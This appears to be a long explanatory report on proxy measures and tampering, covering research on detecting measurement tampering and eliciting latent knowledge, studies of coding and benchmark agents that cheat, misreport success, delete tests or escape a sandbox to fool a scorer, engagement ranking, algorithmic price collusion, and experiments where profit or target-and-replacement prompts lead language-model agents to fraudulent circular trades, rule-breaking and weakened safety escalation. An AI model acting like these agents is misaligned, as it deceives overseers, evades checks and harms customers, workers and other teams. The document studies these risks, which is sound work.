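Roger and colleagues built four sets of examples to test whether a detector could tell real positives from fake ones. Each has a *trusted* part, with cases simple enough for people to be sure the measurements are right, and a larger *untrusted* part that includes some tampering. The detector can be trained on the measurements in both parts, but not on the true outcomes of untrusted cases. Its score is the chance that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 50%.

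| Dataset | Measurements | True outcome | Detection result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault (short programs that alter a list) | Shine, hardness and printed contents | The diamond is still in the list | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | The money is in the account | The best method was far from perfect |
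| Texts edited under a set of rules | Signs of three particular edits | The text met the condition for those edits | The best method beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
| Computer programs | Results of 5 to 10 tests | The program is correct | No new method beat the baselines |

The ceiling is the score of a detector trained on the true outcomes. According to the text of the paper's results section, no method came close to this ceiling on the diamond dataset, but according to a summary table in the same paper, four did.

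The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements, hoping that predicting them well would require it to work out what really happened. They then trained a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. The most consistently useful probe learned to tell trusted cases from untrusted ones with contradictory measurements. The researchers applied it to cases where every measurement was good. It did worst on the computer programs, where contradictory test results are weak evidence of tampering because a program with an honest mistake often fails some tests and passes others.

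These results are preliminary because the language models were small by 2026 standards (350 million to 7 billion parameters) and no agent was trying to get past the detectors. Roger and colleagues list the absence of such an agent as a key limitation, since training an agent against a detector could teach the agent to tamper in ways the detector misses.

Tampering may also be much rarer in a working service than in these datasets. In the diamond training data, one in five of the untrusted cases where every measurement was good was fake. Suppose only 1 good reading in 1,000 is fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine readings. Only about one alarm in 12 would be correct, and people might stop investigating them.

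Later researchers looked for unusual activity inside the model. They tested this approach on *quirky* language models, which are trained to make systematic errors in certain contexts. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes a detector that learns what a model's activity looks like when it answers easy questions reliably, then flags answers that come with different activity. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many such detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks, and the researchers consider the technique not ready for high-stakes use.

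### Can the owner just ask?

An agent that tampers with a thermometer may have the information that the office is cold. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how to train a model to report such facts. Its example is a model that predicts what a camera will show. The model may represent the fact that someone has tampered with the camera, even though the picture looks normal. With a reliable way to get that information, the owner could ask the agent whether the office is warm instead of relying on the thermometer.

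Some evidence suggests that models do hold such information. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites experiments in which a model's internal activity indicated whether a statement was true even when the text was misleading. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to extract the fact was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let it continue. Methods that examined the model's internal activity also helped, but less. The researchers had planted these secrets, so the methods may work less well on information that a model picks up by itself.

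It is hard to train a model to be honest about things developers can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about the weather from one station's reports. If the station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind," developers who grade the answers against a second station can reward the agent for disregarding the gauge. But if nobody measures sunshine, they can't grade answers about sunshine against the truth.

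An agent could therefore learn either to report its best estimate of the truth or to predict which answer the evaluators will accept. Even if every grade is correct, the two strategies can produce the same answers throughout training and then different answers when the evaluators are wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce the honest agent. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce the dishonest agent, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internals.

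### Completion tests have the same weakness

An achievement goal may need only one check, but that check is of little use if it relies on the agent's own report. The `/goal` evaluator in Claude Code, for example, judges only what appears in the conversation.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. At that rate, a person who runs 50 sessions a month should expect about one such report a month. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it couldn't get to work. An evaluator that read only the agent's summary would have approved the work.

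An agent may be able to pass a test without doing the work, even if it can't edit the test. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

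On-call agents that share a memory of past fixes could spread a bad trick in the same way. An owner who finds such a trick should probably delete it from the memory, since marking it as rejected may not be enough.

Telling agents not to cheat also has a limited effect. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more when told not to, but that could be chance, because Kouremetis ran each combination of model, task and instructions only once.

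### How often do agents cheat?

How often models cheat depends heavily on what counts as cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. It tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks in 2026. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives rates from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. The institute regards its figures as lower limits because its automated monitor can miss cases. Questioning the models doesn't make up for the missed cases, because most of them wouldn't admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

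Much of this cheating isn't measurement tampering. Looking up a published solution breaks the rules of a test, but a shop owner would be glad if an agent fixed a broken checkout that way.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, is closer to everyday delegation because it uses ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes three kinds of behavior that count:

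- tampering with the scorer
- reaching the goal in a way that undermines it
- crossing a boundary that the agent shouldn't cross

The cheating rates range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The free space did increase, so the reading was accurate, but the way the agent increased it was wrong. The published rate combines all three kinds of behavior, so it doesn't show how often agents tampered with a measurement.

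The difference between the best and worst models is too large to be chance, but small differences mean little. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The cheating is also hard to detect, because both human reviewers and AI judges make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known loopholes into tasks so that software can reliably detect when an agent uses one. This doesn't work for loopholes the designers didn't think of.

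Reports from users are broader but less reliable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified complaints about AI agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. The model labeled 87 complaints as faked metrics and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody knows how many agent runs the complaints came from, so they can't be used to calculate how often agents do either.

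### Defenses and what they miss

An owner can protect a reading in several ways, and each leaves a different gap.

| Defense | In the shop | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | A second company also tests the checkout | Fees, and time spent resolving disagreements | A change that affects every sensor |
| Known test signals | Staff trigger a harmless practice alert and see whether it arrives | Interruptions | Tampering with the sensor itself |
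| Unannounced checks | A person buys a mug with a real card | Staff time | Anything that happens between checks |
| Separating the agent from the instrument | The agent's account can't change the monitor or its logs | Slower repairs when the monitor breaks | Changes to the sensor's surroundings |
| Later outcomes | The owner compares recorded sales with bank deposits | Delay | Damage that becomes permanent before the check |

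With three sensors, a majority vote can overrule one false reading, but two false readings that agree will outvote the true one. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (2025) notes that methods for combining sensors commonly assume that more than half are sound. No such method can guarantee an accurate result when the number of sensors an attacker has corrupted is unknown. Adding a different kind of measurement may help more than adding another sensor of the same kind. In the office, a gas meter would show that the radiators had been off all week, and a lamp would not affect its reading.

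*Recursive Binary Identification under Data Tampering and Non-Persistent Excitation* (2025) describes a way to test the connection between a sensor and the people who rely on it, with emission control as an application. The method inserts known zeros and ones into the data and compares them with what arrives. If 20 of 100 known zeros arrive as ones, tampering probably affects about 20% of the real zeros. This estimate assumes that the tampering affects test signals and real data alike. The method can't detect a lamp warming a thermometer, because the thermometer's reading arrives unaltered.

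Someone can catch the lamp by checking the office unannounced with another thermometer. If there is a 1 in 30 chance of a check each day, a false reading that continues for 30 days has a 64% chance of being discovered in that time. A check on the first of every month would catch any lamp still in place that day, but an agent that can predict the date could heat the office just for the visit. The owner could use both kinds of check, but that would take more staff time.

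Separation blocks the most direct kind of tampering, since an agent can't silence alerts it has no permission to change. But an agent that maintains a service sometimes has good reason to change an alert, so a person has to review those changes. Separation also works only if agents can't break through the boundary. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents escaped from the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

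Protected logs help an owner reconstruct what happened. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalog by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, includes five incidents in which an agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of these agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all five incidents. This is encouraging, but the catalog can't include incidents that agents hid successfully.

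Later outcomes are often the hardest to fake. Roger and colleagues describe an AI that runs a power plant and fakes its output by hacking the meters, or by buying power and reselling it. The plant's fuel bills would probably reveal either trick. But Roger and colleagues expect that overseers will usually need to judge an AI's actions soon afterwards, perhaps within a week, so they can miss harm that develops slowly. The shop's empty backups could go unnoticed for years unless the owner regularly tries to restore one.

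## What have algorithms told to maximize engagement, prices or returns done?

Companies have used maximizing algorithms for years to fill feeds, set prices and place trades, so there is a long record of what they do. An algorithm that ranks social media posts can fail its users without tampering with the clicks and replies it collects, because people also click on things they would rather not have seen.

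### How an engagement score works

When a user opens X (formerly Twitter), the ranking system estimates, for each candidate post, the probability that this user will like it, repost it, reply to it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and favors the posts with the highest scores:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(repost) + w₃ × P(reply) + …

A trained model supplies the probabilities. People at the company choose the weights, and in doing so they write the objective.

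Twitter published part of its code in 2023. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, the documentation gave a like half the weight of a retweet, and a reply 27 times the weight of a retweet. Twitter later revised the weights, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply.

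Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a bread recipe and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. For a post insulting a politician, both chances are 2%. With the revised weights, the recipe scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.005 ≈ 0.12, and the insult scores 0.5 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.02 = 0.28. The insult ranks higher, even though the user is five times as likely to like the recipe.

A negative weight can reverse this order. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that Twitter's 2023 formula gave a large negative weight to predicted negative feedback, such as a user marking a tweet "not interested." If that weight were −70 and the user had a 0.3% chance of marking the insult this way, the insult would lose 0.21 points and fall below the recipe.

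Scores can also include viewing time. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's ranking reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video. The score in X's 2026 version is still a weighted combination of predicted engagements, according to xAI's documentation. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions, including how many seconds the user will look at the post and whether they will block its author.

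### What Twitter's ranking selected

In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with a chronological one. In a study published in 2025, Milli and colleagues tested whether people also wanted what the ranked feed showed them.

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States, who installed a browser extension that saved the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and hid them from view while doing so. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Because participants had chosen the accounts in the comparison feed, a taste for following angry people can't by itself explain the results.

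The table gives the difference between the feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary among the chronological tweets. A positive number means the ranked feed scored higher.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

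The ranked feed also contained more hostility between political groups (+0.24), and its tweets made readers feel worse about their political opponents (−0.17). Readers also felt a little happier (+0.12), so the ranking seems to have favored emotion in general, and anger most of all. Engagement was a tolerable proxy for what people said they wanted across all tweets, but not for political tweets.

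Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by what that person had asked to see. The new ranking was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility toward those opponents stayed about the same. A proxy closer to people's stated wishes may therefore have its own side effects, though the researchers had only a small pool of tweets to choose from. The audit also took only a snapshot of each feed, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall.

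Ranking did have value for users. Twitter wrote in a 2019 post on the blog of TensorFlow, a machine-learning toolkit, that its metrics and user surveys both showed more satisfaction when the feed put the best tweets first. Twitter was describing its own product, but the audit also found a small overall preference for the ranked tweets.

### Goodhart's law and Facebook's new objective

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, while discussing monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control.

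In a feed, this can happen in two stages. Suppose the number of replies to a post depends equally on how useful and how provocative it is, and that these qualities are unrelated and follow bell curves. If an algorithm picks the posts with the most replies, on average half of their lead in replies over an ordinary post will come from provocation. In this first stage, nobody has changed what they write.

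Writers then adapt to the algorithm, and because provocation is usually easier to add than usefulness, posts come to differ more in how provocative they are. If the standard deviation of provocation doubles, usefulness accounts for only a fifth of the lead in replies, because the shares of usefulness and provocation are proportional to the squares of their standard deviations, which are now in the ratio 1 to 4. Rewarding replies has therefore turned them from a fair guide to usefulness into a poor one.

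In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg changed the goal of Facebook's feed from helping people find relevant content to encouraging "meaningful social interactions," and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. The new score rewarded comments, reactions and reshares. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from internal documents, that a like earned one point and a substantial comment earned 30. Facebook's staff concluded that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments. In 2020 the company removed part of the boost for posts about politics and health. The documents show what employees believed, but they don't separate the effect of the new score from other causes of rising political anger in those years.

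An angrier feed doesn't necessarily change what people think. According to Milli and colleagues, Guess and colleagues experimented with Facebook's and Instagram's ranking and found no significant effect on users' hostility toward political opponents between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. A companion experiment on reshared posts found no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions. These results give good reason to doubt that ranking alone polarizes people within a few months. But the experiments changed only some users' feeds while everyone else kept writing for the usual algorithm, so they couldn't detect any effect that ranking has by changing what people post.

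### Pricing algorithms that learned not to compete

Pricing algorithms usually maximize profit or revenue rather than price itself, because too high a price drives away buyers and reduces both.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let two learning algorithms set prices for rival firms in a simulated market. Each algorithm was designed to maximize its own firm's total discounted profit, with profit in each period calculated as (price − cost) × quantity sold and a discount factor of 0.95. The algorithms couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

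Each algorithm used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values. The table had 3,375 entries, one for each of 15 possible prices in each of 225 situations, where a situation is the pair of prices that the firms charged last time. After every period the algorithm updated one entry:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + 0.95 × best value in the new situation)

Here α is the learning rate, for example 0.15. Early on, the algorithm mostly picked prices at random. Later it nearly always picked the price with the highest value in its table.

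The algorithms earned profits 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. At the competitive level, neither firm can earn more by changing only its own price. At the monopoly level, the firms together earn as much as a single owner of both would.

The algorithms kept prices high by responding to each other's cuts. Suppose the online shop and a rival each earn $300 a week from mugs at a high price and $200 at the competitive price. If the shop undercuts its rival, it earns $400 for one week. The rival then cuts its own price, and both earn $200 for two weeks before prices recover. Compared with keeping its price high, the shop gains $100 in the first week and loses $100 in each of the next two. With a weekly discount factor of 0.95, those losses count as $185, so the shop is worse off for undercutting. With a factor of 0.35, they count as only $47, so it is better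 off. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, lowering the discount factor to 0.35 likewise reduced the profit gain from over 80% to 16%. The gain was also modest when the algorithms had no memory of past prices and so couldn't respond to a cut.

The algorithms learned slowly, taking an average of 850,000 periods to settle with middling settings. That would be 97 years at one price an hour, although prices began to rise much earlier. The result also depends on the algorithm and the market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven other learning algorithms in a market where the firms sell identical products and the cheaper one gets every customer. One of them, UCB, kept prices near the maximum when it played against itself. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price.

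Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that two agents asked to maximize long-run profit kept prices above the competitive level in runs of only 300 periods. A later version of the paper reports the same result with GPT-5.2. How the seller sets up the agent also matters. In Bichler and colleagues' tests, agents that saw the raw history of both firms' prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally revised the range from which their prices were drawn, moved toward competition when they faced each other.

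### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority, so researchers have an unusually complete record. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. Its makers disclose little about how it works, but they advertise algorithms that learn from past sales to maximize profit, usually without human intervention.

To measure what happened next, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had to infer which stations had bought the software. They looked for sudden changes in behavior, such as more price changes a day or faster responses to rivals, and counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures shifted within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, according to Clark and Ershov (2023) in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Most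 of the shifts came in the summer of 2017.

A well-run station might both buy the software and earn more for other reasons, so the researchers relied on how widely each station's brand had adopted it. Support from headquarters makes adoption more likely whatever the local manager is like. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

Margins increased only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the algorithms, and then by almost 40%. Software that only predicted demand better should have helped a station without competitors too, so this pattern suggests the algorithms weakened competition. Where all the stations had adopted them, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately.

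This is strong evidence for a field study, but the researchers inferred adoption from behavior, and the estimates depend on how they did so. In a working paper with the same title, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) inferred adoption from three measures instead of four, classed about 30% of stations as adopters and put the average increase in margins at 9%. In markets with two stations that both adopted, they put the increase at 38%, or 3.2 cents a liter, which is similar to the later figure. Prices in those markets rose by about 4 cents a liter, or €2.00 for a 50-liter tank. Margins there started to rise only about a year after adoption, which fits the slow learning in the simulations. The working paper also found that the highest prices fell at adopting stations with no local rival, which benefited some drivers.

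### RealPage and the landlords

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Critics accuse it of using confidential data to help landlords get the highest possible rent (Rico, 2025). The US Justice Department alleged that the software relied on private information from competing landlords, and that some of its features limited price cuts. If so, the case is closer to several sellers taking advice from one consultant who has seen all their accounts than to the simulations, in which separate algorithms learned to avoid competition.

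RealPage settled with the department in November 2025, and a judge approved the deal in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. Among other things, RealPage has to:

- stop using competitors' private data when it calculates rents
- train its models only on private data that is at least 12 months old
- remove or redesign the features that limited price cuts
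- accept a monitor appointed by the court

None of the published terms changes the software's objective. It may still try to maximize each landlord's revenue, but with less information about other landlords.

Renters also sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court approved settlements of nearly $360 million in October 2026. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing and the court hasn't decided who was right, according to the official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (Angeion Group). The cases therefore leave open how much the software raised rents. Clark and Ershov point out that most countries' competition rules target explicit communication, so they would not prohibit firms from independently adopting software that learns to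 keep prices high.

Rent-setting software can also help tenants. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, cites evidence that it makes rents follow the market more closely, which can lower them in a downturn.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through an automated system that sent its orders to stock exchanges. Courthouse News reports that the system sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers. According to Investment Executive, it traded more than 397 million shares in the 45 minutes after the market opened.

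The system that failed at Knight Capital wasn't maximizing anything, though people often cite the case as a warning about profit-seeking algorithms. Each customer order was an achievement goal, and its stop condition was that the firm had bought or sold the right number of shares. UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* explains that a coding defect left the system unable to recognize when it had filled an order.

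Knight's other safeguards failed too. According to the SEC, the US markets regulator, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that Knight's tool for monitoring financial risk wasn't connected to order entry, so it couldn't stop the trading. Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an outside consultant to review its controls.

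Asking whether a flawless program with the same objective would have done the same thing helps separate software errors from harm caused by the objective. At Knight, a flawless program would have stopped after filling the 212 orders. In the pricing simulations, it probably would have charged similarly high prices. Calvano and colleagues checked whether either algorithm could have earned more by changing its strategy while the other kept its own. The possible gain was usually below 0.5%, so the high prices came from pursuing profit well.

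Trading algorithms can also do this kind of harm. Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which speculators' learning algorithms sustained profits above the competitive level, at other investors' expense. But Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld found in 2011 that automated trading had narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices for large stocks on the New York Stock Exchange, which makes trading cheaper.

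### How open-ended were these objectives?

These systems had goals that no amount of engagement or profit would complete, but they had few ways to pursue them. A ranking system can only choose and order posts. A pricing algorithm can only choose a price, and many commercial pricing tools let the seller set a minimum and a maximum. Like the controllers in cooling plants, these systems had no means of gathering resources or resisting shutdown. Their history provides good evidence about bad proxies but little about the more drastic incentives that theorists attribute to maximizers.

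People also kept changing the objectives. Platforms often adjust the weights in their formulas, add penalties for blocks and reports, and test each version on users before adopting it. Over several years, "maximize engagement" meant a series of different formulas, and staff replaced each one when they disliked its results.

Whether anyone makes such a correction depends on who is harmed. A user who dislikes the feed may leave, so a platform has reason to look for signs of annoyance and subtract them from the score. When a driver pays an extra €2.00 for petrol, the station's data show a higher margin, which the software was meant to achieve. Knight was losing its own money and stopped within the hour, whereas the renters' settlement covers leases from October 2018 to November 2025.

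## How does an instruction to maximize change a language model's behavior?

A language-model agent that runs a shop can pursue a maximization goal in many more ways than a ranking or pricing algorithm can, because it can write to suppliers, edit records and choose what to tell its owner. Its goal is a sentence in its instructions, so researchers can measure the sentence's effect by giving a model the same task with and without it.

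### A profit objective and a safety report

In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) gave eight language models the role of financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. In each trial, the model read one document with an ambiguous warning sign and a reassuring comment from a company expert. In one document, recordable safety incidents had risen from one to two to four in successive quarters, and the safety coordinator said that four was still below the company's threshold for telling the board.

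Some prompts contained no objective. Others had an extra paragraph that made maximizing profitability the model's primary objective and warned against both escalating routine issues and missing serious ones.

Over 3,600 trials, this paragraph raised the share of answers that accepted the expert's reassurance by 6.8 percentage points. Models recommended telling the board in 74.4% of trials without the paragraph and 60.5% with it. A longer version that listed the costs of both kinds of mistake had a slightly smaller effect.

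The models still mentioned the risk in their written reasoning more than 99% of the time under every prompt, but they used profit differently as an argument when given the objective. Without the objective, 56% of the reasoning traces cited profit as a reason to escalate, for example because a lawsuit would cost more than an investigation. With the objective, 46% did, and the share that used profit to dismiss the risk rose from 24% to 36%.

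Individual models varied widely around the average. OpenAI's o4-mini shifted by about 21 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model barely shifted. In a small follow-up, o4-mini's shift fell to about 3 points when it was set to reason for longer.

The documents were chosen because a competent reviewer could go either way on them, so accepting the reassurance wasn't necessarily a mistake. When the danger was clear, such as an immediate fire hazard, every model escalated whatever its objective.

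### Direction or lack of a ceiling?

The warning against escalating routine issues could explain part of these results, so another 3,240 trials on four of the models omitted it and varied only the objective. The table shows most of the objectives.

| Objective | Change in answers that accept the reassurance (points) |
|---|---|
| Maximize efficiency | +9.7 |
| Maximize growth | +9.7 |
| Maximize profit | +8.3 |
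| Use sound business judgment | +7.2 |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 |
| Safety only | +0.6 |

The "sound business judgment" objective changed the answers almost as much as maximizing profit did, although it isn't a maximization goal. The difference was about four answers, with 360 trials per objective. These models seem to have responded mainly to the goal's focus on business interests and less to its lack of a limit. The experiment can't settle this, because none of its objectives was a business goal with a limit, such as reaching a set profit.

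According to So, the result for the safety objective rules out simple obedience, since an obedient model would have become more cautious. This may not follow, because every prompt already included company policies calling for worrying safety trends to be reported to the board, so a safety objective may have added little.

Models pursuing a business objective can follow a clear rule more reliably than an ambiguous warning. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a supplier of toner cartridges while keeping costs down. A regulation required certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's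 compliance fell from 100% to 34%. With a fine attached, the model apparently treated the rule as another cost to weigh. An owner who adds constraints to a profit goal should probably state them as requirements and leave out the penalties for breaking them.

### A coffee business with and without a target

So's models only wrote assessments, whereas the agents in *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) ran whole firms in a simulated coffee trade with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. Each agent had to maximize its own firm's net income. Eight models took turns running one of the roasters for 90 simulated days, and the researchers observed no misconduct. No model traded with the rival roaster or messaged it.

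Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, about $15,900, partly through tough but ordinary bargaining with the two farmers. Maximizing did come at the farmers' expense here. They earned about $3,100 between them in its runs, compared with $5,000 to $13,000 when other models ran the roaster.

The researchers then gave both roasters a fixed target of $20,000 in revenue over 30 days, more than any model had reached in a run of that length. They told each agent that it would keep its role if it hit the target and be replaced if it missed. They also told it that profit was irrelevant and that it could choose its own methods.

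GPT-6 Astra, which ran one roaster, responded by proposing circular trades. When another copy of GPT-6 Astra ran the rival, the two firms sold each other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each booked $30,000 in revenue, though neither ended up with more coffee or money than before.

A target of $8,000 in net income led to a similar scheme, in which firms sold each other overpriced coffee. Each firm booked its sale as profit at once, while the coffee it had bought stayed on its books as an asset. In one run, two roasters sold each other a single kilogram for $12,000, and one then turned away real orders to avoid using up its expensive kilogram. The scheme became rare when the simulation marked leftover stock down to market prices at the end of the run.

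The table shows in how many of three runs an inflated circular trade took place.

| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Net-income target | Net-income target, stock marked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target and faced the same threat, but it declined every such proposal.

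The two copies of GPT-6 Astra stopped their inflated trades when given one extra sentence that either announced an outside audit or prohibited the trades as fraud. The agents then pursued the revenue target, which was still a bad proxy for the health of the business, by selling real coffee below cost. The roaster's revenue fell from about $34,500 to about $17,300, missing the target, and its small profit became a loss of $2,000 to $4,000.

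CoffeeBench can't show which change caused the fraud, because it introduced the target, the threat, the freedom to use any method and the shorter run at the same time.

### Is an unreachable target riskier than an open-ended goal?

There is a simple argument that it should be. Suppose the online shop can take in $60,000 honestly this month. Its agent could instead try a fraud that has an even chance of working. The shop would take in $90,000 if the fraud worked and only $20,000 if someone discovered it.

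| Goal | Score for honest work | Average score for fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize revenue | $60,000 | $55,000 |
| Reach $50,000 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reach $80,000 | 0 | 0.5 |

Only the $80,000 target favors fraud, because the honest $60,000 misses it and so counts for nothing. The maximizer is honest only while fraud earns less on average. If the chance of discovery fell to 20%, fraud would average $76,000 and the maximizer would choose it too, while an agent with the $50,000 target would still have no reason to commit fraud.

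*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) comes closest to testing the difference between reachable and unreachable targets. Its benchmark, EconSafeBench, includes runs in which an agent makes decisions over 30 periods and remembers the earlier ones. In the control runs for investing and hiring, the target stayed at its starting level and all eight models obeyed the rules throughout. In the other runs, the target got harder every ten periods.

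Agents that managed investments stayed within a limit on risky holdings for the first ten periods. Once no permitted trade could meet the target, they broke the limit in 87.5% of their decisions on average. Most models went abruptly from full compliance to breaking the limit at least 90% of the time. In the hiring runs, the final cost target was a wage of 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five models then paid the illegal wage at least some of the time, and three never did. One of those three, GPT-5.4, had broken the investment limit every time after no permitted trade could meet the target.

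*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) includes an open-ended goal, which EconSafeBench's long runs don't. Its agents choose internet memes to post in order to earn karma, a score based on upvotes. Some of the memes contain slurs, invented claims or calls for violence. In the survival version, an agent that doesn't reach 50,000 karma is eliminated, and the prompt adds a history of losses and some blame. This version raised the share of harmful choices for all ten models, by 14.83 points on average.

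Sakib and colleagues then varied the parts of the prompt separately, using three of the models.

| Change to the prompt | Change in harmful choices (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize karma aggressively, with no target | −2.0 | −12.2 to +8.2 |
| Threatening language alone | −3.0 | −10.1 to +3.0 |
| Target raised from 25,000 to 50,000, no elimination | −1.0 | −10.2 to +8.2 |
| Elimination for missing the 50,000 target | +9.2 | +1.0 to +17.3 |

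Only the elimination rule had a clear effect. But the intervals are wide, and in an earlier breakdown by the same researchers, the higher target alone raised harmful choices by 9.3 points. All the agents were already playing for karma, so the test measures the effect of adding emphasis on maximizing to an existing goal. In *MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025), a prompt stressing the importance of the goal cut some older models' safety scores by more than ten points.

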